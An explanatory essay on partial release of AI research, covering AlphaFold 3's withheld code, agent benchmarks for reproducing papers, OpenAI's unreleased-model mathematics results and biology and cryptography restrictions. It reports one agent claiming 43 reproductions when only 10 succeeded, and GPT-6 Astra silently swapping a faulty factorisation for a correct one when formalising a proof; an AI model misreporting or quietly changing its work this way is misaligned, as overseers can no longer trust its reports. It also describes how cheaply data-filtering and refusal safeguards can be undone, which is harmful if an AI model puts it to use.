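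DeepMind soon promised to release the code within half a year, and did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use. Only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told a mailing list that approval took two or three days. For the first six months, the restrictions had affected both academics and drug companies. After the release, academics could check most of what they had complained about, but drug companies still could not use the model commercially.

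Chai Discovery, a start-up in San Francisco, released a similar model called Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper and two months before DeepMind released its code. By the company's own figures, Chai-1 correctly placed small molecules on proteins in 77% of cases in a standard test, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. The paper evidently contained enough detail for a well-funded team of specialists to match the result. OpenFold3, an open rebuild that Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* covered in October 2025, came almost a year after the official code. The chair of OpenFold's executive committee works at a biotechnology company, and DeepMind's licence probably explains much of why people still wanted to rebuild a model that academics could already download.

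Withholding AlphaFold 3's code preserved some commercial advantage for DeepMind for at least four months, and for longer over competitors who could not rebuild the model themselves. But the most capable competitors could rebuild it from the paper, while academics who wanted to check the paper's claims had to wait until DeepMind reversed its decision to withhold the code.

### AI agents that rebuild from text

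Rebuilding a paper's code used to require a skilled programmer with a lot of time. An AI agent, a model that can write and run programs and work through a long task by itself, can now do part of the job. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could rebuild 20 papers from ICML 2024 without seeing the original code. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, worked with the papers' authors to break the papers down into 8,316 requirements. They ran each agent's program on a fresh machine, so that it could not just print the published numbers, and had another model grade the results.

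The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the available credit. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then hardly improved, while the people started slowly and overtook it after about a day. Everyone in the test had notes from the original authors clarifying their papers, which a stranger would lack.

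Scores have since risen very quickly. In August 2026 Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, published PaperBench scores of 93.0% for its model Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. These scores come from a cheaper version of the test, called Code-Dev, in which a model reads the agent's code and judges whether it looks right, but nobody runs the code. In 2025 o1 scored 43.4% on this version but only 24.4% on the full one, and Starace and colleagues found that scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated. The new scores therefore show that AI agents can write plausible code for nearly everything in a machine-learning paper, which they could not do 16 months earlier, but not whether that code reproduces the published results.

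Salunkhe and colleagues did run the experiments. For each paper, they chose one result in advance to reproduce, usually from the cheapest experiment that supported the main claim, and gave an AI agent whatever the authors had released. A second model checked the logs to make sure the agent had produced its number itself and not copied it from the paper.

| What the authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
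|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 27% |
| No code, public data | 15% |

The drop from 41% to 15% is only a rough measure of what withholding code achieves, because the three groups contain different papers, and those without code may also be harder or worse written. The released code may have been in some agents' training data, which would raise the first two figures. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the models behind Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest agents would probably have done better in every row.

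*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) tested stronger models on papers from other sciences. Its 93 tasks required the agent to operate specialist software, for example to simulate an antenna or calculate the properties of a material. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 59% of the requirements on average, but it fully reproduced only 13 papers (14%). For 71 of the 93 papers, no agent achieved a full reproduction. Average scores by field ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

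In both studies, the agents were better at building experiments than at checking them. Across all the models Wu and colleagues tested, agents earned an average of about 62% of the credit for setting up and running an experiment, but 43% for showing that the outcome supported the paper's claim. In one task, on a device for coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra ran everything successfully but earned less than half the credit for validation. The most common mistake Salunkhe and colleagues saw was writing the whole method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. Agents that succeeded tended to test each rebuilt component before devoting computing power to it. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, reported that it had reproduced 43 papers but had reproduced only 10.

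Agents do much better when the code is available and they only need to run it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a test in which the agent gets a link to a paper's code and has to run it to reproduce one chosen result. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have more or less solved the original version of that test. Checks like this are becoming easy to run on any paper whose authors share working code, and a lab that withholds its code opts out of them.

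In the event that Abid describes, 1,221 participants and their agents spent 19 days examining 2,226 of the papers accepted at ICML 2026. They fully reproduced 266 of them, about 12%, and confirmed at least one claim in 51%. In 23% they found at least one claim that was false or disputed. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later overturned some of the refutations, but several authors confirmed the problems and began to correct their papers. Many of the remaining cases stayed undecided because something was missing from the release or the participants could only run a small version of the experiment.

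### What agents change, and what still stops a rebuild

Trying to rebuild a paper's work now costs very little. The runs by Salunkhe and colleagues cost about $12 each, or $66 for each confirmed reproduction, including those where the authors had shared their code. A competitor or a criminal could try the same paper dozens of times. Repetition would not always help, because the successes Wu and colleagues saw were concentrated on a few papers, and for most of the others, no model succeeded. But the low rates of full reproduction understate how much agents help someone who only wants a working tool, because that person doesn't need to match the published figure to within a few per cent and can find out whether the tool works by using it.

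The company that runs a model can make it refuse such work. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, refused between 12% and 14% of the tasks that Wu and colleagues set. The other eight systems refused none. Some of those eight have weights that anyone can download, and users can modify such models to remove any tendency to refuse. Qwen released the weights of the model on which Qwen3.8-Max is based, so no one can now restrict the use of a model that writes research code very well.

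Missing data is a more lasting obstacle than missing code. An agent can write a program from a description, but it cannot recover a hospital's records or a company's logs of user queries. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test this, because they used only papers with public data.

A lack of computing power did not hold the agents back in their study. The most expensive experiments were allowed 96 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, at a cost of under $200. On these, the agents used 6% of their allowance and succeeded once in 48 runs, so they usually failed long before it ran out. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes thousands of such chips for weeks or months. Raff had access to a cluster of machines but never reproduced a paper that needed one. He was not sure whether the missing details or the difficulty of programming a cluster was to blame. Agents may well help with the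 programming, but researchers would still need the chips.

Withholding code therefore protects less than it might seem. If a result needs a huge cluster or private data, a fraudster could not use it even with the code. If it needs only an ordinary computer and a short program, the fraudster or an AI agent can write the program from the paper. The code matters most for results that need little computing power but are difficult to implement, and AI agents are shrinking this group. Withholding weights protects more, because anyone who has them benefits from the data and computing power already used to train the model. DeepMind followed this logic in its November release, opening the code to anyone who accepted the licence but the weights only to approved academics.

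### The case for and against

The argument for paper-only release is that it spreads ideas while making casual misuse harder. The evidence suggests that it does spread ideas, since Raff rebuilt most of the papers he tried and Chai Discovery matched AlphaFold 3 in four months. The claim about misuse was more convincing when an expert needed several weeks to write the program. A person with no skill and no patience still gets less from a paper than from a finished program, and the 15% success rate for papers without code suggests that an agent will often fail to build the program for them. But this protection depends on agents staying bad at a task they have been getting better at quickly. For a dangerous method, it is safer to leave the details out of the paper too, though honest readers then learn less from it.

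Researchers seem fairly comfortable with papers that come without code. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work, 84% said that researchers must share a general description of their methods every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. On average, they thought that researchers should be encouraged, but not forced, to share code and training data. People in companies and universities gave similar answers. Most respondents (59%) also wanted institutions to review work for possible harm before publishing it. Only 17% of those contacted replied to the survey. Sharing code has also become more common since then, so a survey today might find less tolerance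 for papers without it.

The argument against publishing without code is that authors get credit for a claim that nobody can properly check. Readers take publication in *Nature* or at ICML as a sign that experts have examined the work. But reviewers at ICML 2026 accepted hundreds of papers with at least one false or disputed claim, even though many authors there share their code. Nobody has shown that papers without code contain more errors, but their errors are harder to find, and an outsider who fails to reproduce the result can prove very little. A company benefits from a strong claim that nobody can refute, whether or not it is true.

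A lab could answer much of this objection without publishing its code by letting reviewers run it in confidence. For labs that won't, the ASBMB article suggests delaying journal publication. In its view, DeepMind should have described AlphaFold 3 in a preprint, a paper posted without peer review, or even in a blog post, until it was ready to release everything needed to reproduce the work. Scientists would have learned about the method just as early, and DeepMind could have kept its code private for as long as it liked, giving up only the journal's endorsement in the meantime.

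## Published results from models outsiders cannot use

When DeepMind published the AlphaFold 3 paper, it withheld the program the paper described. In 2026 a different kind of partial release became common in mathematics, in which a lab publishes a complete result but withholds the model that found it, and often the prompts (the instructions people gave the model). OpenAI did this in May with a disproof of a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős proposed in 1946, and by the end of October it had published hundreds more results this way.

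Readers can check a complete proof without access to the lab's model. If they also want to know how the lab got the result, and whether they could get similar results the same way, they depend on what else the lab discloses.

### What a Lean proof settles

In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the flow of fluids that carries a million-dollar prize. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he did not think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side". Mathematicians could still be confident in the theorem because OpenAI had released a proof of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

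A written proof can be wrong even when the Lean proof beside it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* by giving GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model quietly switched to the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

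Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes release. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves slightly less. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI told the Hindustan Times that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Even so, a mathematician who builds on a lemma from the paper may be relying on something no computer has checked.

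Lean also does not check whether a lab's public claims about a proof are accurate. In November 2026, the committee in charge of OpenAI's proof on Yang–Mills, another prize problem, released the Lean code, so outsiders could see exactly which theorem it proved. Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that OpenAI's claim to have proved part of the problem was "extremely misleading". The official description of the prize problem excludes this type of existence proof unless it comes with further properties of the theory, which Woit says OpenAI had not separately established.

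Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than writing it for people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the 18-page disproof of Erdős's conjecture became 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A lab that publishes hundreds of proofs at once may therefore publish many before a computer has checked them.

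### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI set a fairly good precedent in February 2026, when it ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) made all ten attempts public, although the company expected only about half to be correct, and the accompanying paper included example prompts. OpenAI also admitted that staff had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry and had picked the best of several attempts for some problems. The experiment was untidy, but readers could see roughly how much help the model had received.

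The August release covered ten harder problems, in fields from sphere packing to quantum complexity. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited the results to an internal version of Astra, its next major model, and came with a Lean proof of each. It also included the model's account of its thinking. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the model had reconstructed this account from reasoning records that OpenAI did not publish. Readers therefore could not check the account against those records.

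OpenAI said the tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, cost roughly $2,000. Its wording suggests this was the total for all ten solutions, though Willison read it as the cost of each. He called the release "a decent level of transparency" but wanted to see the prompts. He also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

OpenAI had also said that no one had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without properly citing it. Lean cannot detect missing citations, so readers had to find the borrowed ideas themselves.

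OpenAI said much more about its process for Navier–Stokes. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that found the solution about 88 hours after the company launched the first ones. Before that, nearly 100 agents had worked together for about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. Staff then moved agents over from other prize problems and gave them that solution to work from. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share the most useful ideas from each group with the others.

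For its October release, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data that might contain errors.

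A day later OpenAI withdrew three of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would have made the total less impressive but done the company little other harm.

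| | August: ten results | September: Navier–Stokes | October: 722 manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proofs | All ten | Yes, but different in places from the paper | About 42% of main results |
| Model | Internal version of Astra | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| Prompts | Withheld | Described publicly, offered in private to two mathematicians | Withheld |
| Reasoning | The model's own reconstruction | An outline of how staff directed the agents | Summaries for 10 of 372 families |
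| Cost | About $2,000 in tokens | "Millions of dollars" | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Problems tried | Not stated | All open Millennium Prize problems and some others | About 4,000, with no list of failures |

The results also differ in how easily others could repeat them. If OpenAI released the October model and its prompt, a university could afford to try it on a few problems, since the average result took only about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Few universities could spend millions of dollars on a Navier–Stokes attempt, even if they had the model.

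OpenAI released Astra to the public in September, so outsiders could try the August problems on a version of the model that had solved them. But the solutions were public by then, so a successful rerun would not show that the model could discover a proof, because it might have found the solution online or seen it in training. To test that, outsiders need access before the solutions are published, or new problems of similar difficulty.

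### Why failed attempts matter

Suppose OpenAI spent $200 on each of the ten problems it solved in August. If it tried only those ten, a solution costs about $200. If it tried 1,000 problems at the same price, it spent $200,000, or $20,000 per solution. A mathematician with one open problem and $200 to spend would expect to succeed in the first case and almost certainly fail in the second. The published proofs don't show how many problems OpenAI tried, so readers can't tell from them which case is true.

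Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results like these as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. That term is accurate for ten selected successes, but estimating how often a model succeeds requires counting its failures too.

The October figures suggest a success rate of roughly 9%, with 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, but some of those results are only partial progress. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only what it considered significant, so the model may also have solved problems that nobody outside the company has seen.

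It also matters who chose the problems. Several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they seemed too specialised or too contrary to expert belief for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. A model that sets its own problems may pick ones it can solve, and its success rate would then be a poor guide to how it handles problems that mathematicians bring to it. Google DeepMind said that its AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. That rate of 2.5% is lower than 9%, but it is easier to interpret because Erdős posed the problems long before anyone built the model.

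Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well as those it solved. Researchers could then see whether the failures cluster in particular fields and try the same problems on the next model. They would also avoid paying for attempts that OpenAI already knows are likely to fail.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

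The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the motion of a fluid that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI showed that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and the official prize rules allow such a force. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without viscosity.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems when they made a breakthrough on 15 August. They had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Scientific American reported that, according to Buckmaster, they had checked their proof in Lean, but the models' explanation was barely readable. The two men were rewriting it step by step when news of their work began to spread.

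By OpenAI's account, its staff heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The company was training a new model that was doing unusually well in tests, and set it to work on all the open Millennium problems. On 6 September, after checking its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, OpenAI contacted the pair because it believed they had solved the same problem. It offered to publish at the same time and to recognise their priority. It then learned that they had solved the Euler problem with an outside force, while its own agents had solved the version without one. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed their specific user data. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

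Buckmaster published a statement with the pair's hastily finished papers, and Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes parts of it. Buckmaster says he asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt and got no direct answer for some time. Eventually OpenAI agreed that it had sent it after information about the pair's work had reached the company. He also asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. He alleges that OpenAI concentrated on versions of the problem with an outside force only after it heard about their work. OpenAI says it gave different versions, including those with a force, to separate groups of agents.

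They also disagreed about credit. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI offered to let him write a paper on its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, because he worked for a competitor. A commenter on Woit's blog who met the two mathematicians that week wrote that both said they had stayed up the night before publication rushing to finish the papers and the statement. After seeing their work, Altman wrote that "the approaches appear to be different", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

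Both sides agree that OpenAI started after it heard something about a solution, but they dispute how much its staff knew and whether they used it. Dated prompts would show when someone first told the agents to try an outside force. OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all its prompts, which counts in its favour. But prompts can't show whether the Codex sessions affected the model's training, and OpenAI does not claim to know for certain.

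The rumour was wrong about what the pair had solved, yet it helped persuade OpenAI to spend millions of dollars. "We were curious if ours could do it too", Altman wrote. He said the rumours were on the internet, but the earliest one Woit could find there dated from 4 September, three days after the effort began. Willison compares the episode to computer security, where a rumour of a software flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. Researchers who want time to write up a discovery properly therefore have a reason to hide even the subject they are working on. One commenter on Woit's blog thought mathematicians might need to be as secretive as Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for years and told almost nobody.

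### Calls for a record of the process

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Woit (2026) argued in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians should borrow a rule from experimental science. Anyone who uses AI agents to prove something would have to explain in detail how they did it, including which agents and training data they used, what prompts they gave and when. Others could then adopt and improve the method, and the record would help settle disputes over priority. Journals could also treat a result that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that needed original human work.

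Several of his readers disagreed. One replied that anyone can recheck a Lean proof, which makes it more reproducible than most mathematical research. This reader added that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable, and that describing an idea that came while taking out the bins would not help anyone else have it. Another asked whether someone who finds a valid counterexample to a conjecture has any duty to say how they found it. Michael Bussmann wondered why mathematicians should demand more of a language model than of a colleague, who could say that the answer came in the shower. He added that papers in experimental physics rarely contain enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work.

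These replies are right that a proof's correctness does not depend on whether a person, one agent or 10,000 agents found it. Woit answered that he wanted mathematicians to understand the new tools and decide how to deal with them, and that reproducibility was not his point. The comparison with human inspiration is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI can copy its prompts and its records of what the agents did, while nobody can copy the state of mind someone was in while taking out the bins. Another reader objected that outsiders would also need the model's weights to reproduce the result. Even without the weights, the prompts would show how much of the approach people had supplied, which is directly relevant to the dispute with Buckmaster.

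The most detailed proposal came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says OpenAI formed the group, but AGMAI says OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board and they decided, with the company's agreement, to set up an independent group instead. AI companies do not pay the members, and the group cannot make decisions for any company.

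AGMAI's statement of 29 September, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group begins by asking labs "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" that most scientists cannot use. It worries that labs with private models will get ahead of everyone else and create a two-tier system, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*.

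The rest of the statement is practical advice for labs that continue anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should take responsibility for it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. For results that nobody yet understands, AGMAI asks the lab to publish:

- the name of the model, the prompts and a summary of its reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost of the computing
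- how the lab chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve

The lab should also search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, put proofs into Lean as far as possible and deposit papers in a repository that no AI lab controls. AGMAI also wants labs to help pay for understanding the results, but wants existing non-profits to decide how to spend the money.

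Labs can meet most of these requests without giving outsiders access to the model. They already have the prompts, the costs and the list of attempts, so compiling a record would take little work. A detailed account of how to direct thousands of agents might help competitors, so a lab has a commercial reason to withhold some of it. That reason is much weaker for the October release, where most results came from a single prompt.

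The opening request would have a much greater drawback. If OpenAI had followed it, mathematicians might have waited months for results that they could already read and check in October. But they would have had a fairer chance to find those results themselves, and could have tested the model while the answers were still unknown. AGMAI's first principle is that labs should release significant results as soon as possible, so it does not want them to hide what they have already found.

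### What the labs have done since

OpenAI consulted AGMAI before the October release and followed some of its advice. It gave the number of problems tried and an estimate of the computing used. It released the results without waiting to put every proof into Lean, and promised to pay for workshops on understanding the results. But it did not publish the prompts or name the model. It put the papers in its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and said it was still looking into community-run alternatives. It also said it would keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics.

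The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected that OpenAI had ignored the central request of the advisory group AGMAI. AHM (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Its criticism of OpenAI for claiming AGMAI's authority has some merit, because the company cited the group's advice while continuing the practice the group had asked it to stop. Still, OpenAI disclosed more about failed attempts in the October release than in the August one.

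Anthropic has sometimes disclosed more. According to Willison, its July 2026 report on weaknesses in cryptography included some of the prompts and the amount the company had spent on tokens, $100,000. But a commenter on Woit's blog accused Alpöge of publishing several mathematical results found with Claude without sharing any prompts or records of the process.

Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems, but it did not publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Such a delay gives the lab time to develop the method further while other researchers can see only the results.

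In its next major release, on 26 October, OpenAI published the model's output for the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, and for its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. It published no proof for Yang–Mills at first. The committee's November release included the Lean code, a validation and an assessment, but still not the 1,147-page explanation. Woit reports that within hours other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations from the code and publishing them.

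## Staying out of sensitive research areas

The advisory group AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematics on private models, mainly because such testing was unfair to other mathematicians. A lab may also restrict research on a subject because the results could hurt people.

### Four kinds of restriction

Suppose a lab worries that AI could help someone make a dangerous virus. It can choose not to research the subject. It can build a biological model but leave dangerous viruses out of the training data. It can study the subject only to find out how dangerous its models are. Or it can do the research in full and withhold the findings.

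| Practice | Who decides | When | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not starting the research | Researchers, managers or funders, sometimes a whole field together | Before any work | The useful results, and the chance to learn that the fear was mistaken |
| Leaving sensitive data out of training | The team building the model | Before training | The model's skill in that area, for vaccine researchers as well as criminals |
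| Research only to test for danger | The lab's testers and managers, sometimes with a government agency | Usually before a model's release | Useful applications that nobody pursues |
| Doing the research and withholding the findings | Managers, sometimes with officials | After the discovery | Outside checking, and a warning precise enough for everyone to act on |

A lab could say it is "being careful" whether it avoids a sensitive research area or does the research and withholds its findings. But if it withholds findings, it still has dangerous knowledge on its own computers to protect, which it wouldn't have if it had never started the research.

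Research meant only to test for danger can also produce findings that a lab may want to withhold. In biology, testers can measure how well a model predicts the properties of a virus without making anything. In cryptography, the only sure way to find out whether a model can break a code is to let it try, and a successful test breaks the code. Something like this happened in 2026.

### Deciding before the work begins

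Whittlestone and Ovadya tentatively suggest assessing a project's risks before it starts. A lab that did so could drop a dangerous direction or monitor it more closely.

Avoiding a sensitive research area arguably lets a lab be more open than censoring the results later. A lab that turns down a project can usually explain why in public, because it has no results to give away, and it can publish the rest of its work in full. If it censors a finished paper instead, someone has to choose which details to cut and then guard them indefinitely, the researchers lose credit for work they have already done, and readers can't tell whether the details were withheld to protect the public or the company. Whittlestone and Ovadya also worry that restricting publication gives a few wealthy groups too much control over advances in AI, but a lab gains no such control from research it never did.

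When researchers avoid an area, nobody learns what the work would have shown, including whether the danger was real. Biologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they had just learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University put off an experiment that would have placed DNA from a monkey tumour virus in a common gut bacterium, after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments of this kind.

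About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide how to proceed. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the work proved safer than people had feared.

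Berg later said that scientists everywhere had complied with the pause. It required fairly little of them, since it lasted about seven months, covered a short list of experiments, and came with a plan for a meeting to reconsider it. Scientists also needed to do the research to discover that they had been too worried. Under a permanent ban, they would have stayed worried, and the world would not have the insulin that engineered bacteria now produce.

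In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked for something closer to a permanent ban on creating mirror bacteria. They wanted researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody could make them at the time, and the scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, thought it would take at least a decade. They published their reasons at length and did not object to research on individual mirror-image molecules, which might make useful drugs.

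Both groups could say fairly precisely what they wanted people to avoid. This is much harder with general-purpose AI, as Whittlestone and Ovadya acknowledge, because the same ability serves many purposes. A lab that wanted to avoid code-breaking might still produce a model capable of it by training the model to be very good at mathematics, so avoiding code-breaking completely might mean giving up advanced mathematics.

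Whittlestone and Ovadya still think early assessment could identify some research that isn't worth prioritising. That seems right for narrow projects, such as a tool with one obvious use or a data set on one dangerous subject. It seems harder for a general model, because a lab can't easily decide in advance what the model will be able to do, even if it restricts what its staff ask the model to do.

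AI also lacks some of the conditions that helped at Asilomar. Company scientists already dominate AI, and Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that once this happened in a field, it would be too late for agreements like Asilomar's. He said scientists from publicly funded institutions should seek such agreements as early as possible.

### Leaving pathogens out of biological models

Developers have been able to exclude sensitive areas more precisely in biology. Their models learn from databases of DNA or proteins that label many entries by source organism, so a developer can remove a whole group of viruses before training.

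The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that, in their tests, this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Their model became substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly worse at predicting how they affect other proteins.

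The exclusion had the effect the developers wanted at release, but both models have downloadable weights, so anyone can continue training them on other data. In 2025, Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had excluded, and some of its potentially dangerous abilities improved. They had no version of Evo 2 trained without the exclusion to compare it with, so they could not say how much of the original restriction they had undone.

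O'Brien and colleagues studied general language models the same year. They found that leaving sensitive text out of the training data was much harder to reverse than safeguards added after training, such as teaching the model to refuse. Still, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing such filtering costs less than $100.

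Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made the missing comparison for biology by training protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. They then tried to restore the capabilities that the models trained without viral proteins had lost.

Leaving out the data worked better in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the restricted models improved only 36% as much as unrestricted ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. This small effect on other proteins is much of the appeal of leaving out the data.

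Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they measured how well the models made predictions, not whether anyone could use them to do harm. The $80 also leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data, though most of it is public.

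On this evidence, leaving out data stops people who use a model as released, but it would not stop a determined group with some expertise. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or that someone should control access to the data. Their results suggest that controlling the data might work, because the models became good at a group of viruses mainly by training on data about that group rather than about other groups. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that people who test a model before its release should also ask what it could do after someone trains it on more biological data. They may have to guess, because companies and governments hold data that outsiders can't examine.

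Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, in which developers confine the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training so that they can remove it before release. They can then give everyone the model without that part and give the full model to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Developers have to decide whom to trust, but this method preserves the useful knowledge.

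The group thought its main finding, that a common safeguard is cheap to undo, might be an information hazard. It published the finding anyway so that developers would not rely on the safeguard, but withheld the weights, the code and the data sets it had prepared. That seems sensible, though the paper also explains how to reproduce the results, and a skilled reader could probably do without the code.

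### The cryptography findings

Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that would take an attacker far too long to solve. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve some of these problems, so governments want everyone to move to "post-quantum" standards based on different ones. In late 2026, AI companies had two sets of findings about cryptography. Anthropic published one, while OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the details of the other.

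The published findings were about lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that two of the new standards rely on. Unreleased Claude models had found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some lattice problems, but only with keys much larger than anyone uses. For keys of realistic size, the method was far slower than existing attacks. Anthropic said the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice the two standards use, and that three other papers raised its confidence in another type.

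Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and several cryptographers in November, and the secret started to leak before Anthropic published. *Nature* was speculating about a devastating breakthrough by 26 November, according to Knodel (2026) in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. Three days later Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he knew about Anthropic's paper from a briefing, posted a cryptographic hash of its title. A hash can safely hide a whole paper, but a title is short enough to guess, and Hoskinson hadn't added random text to prevent this. The title was public by the next morning, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

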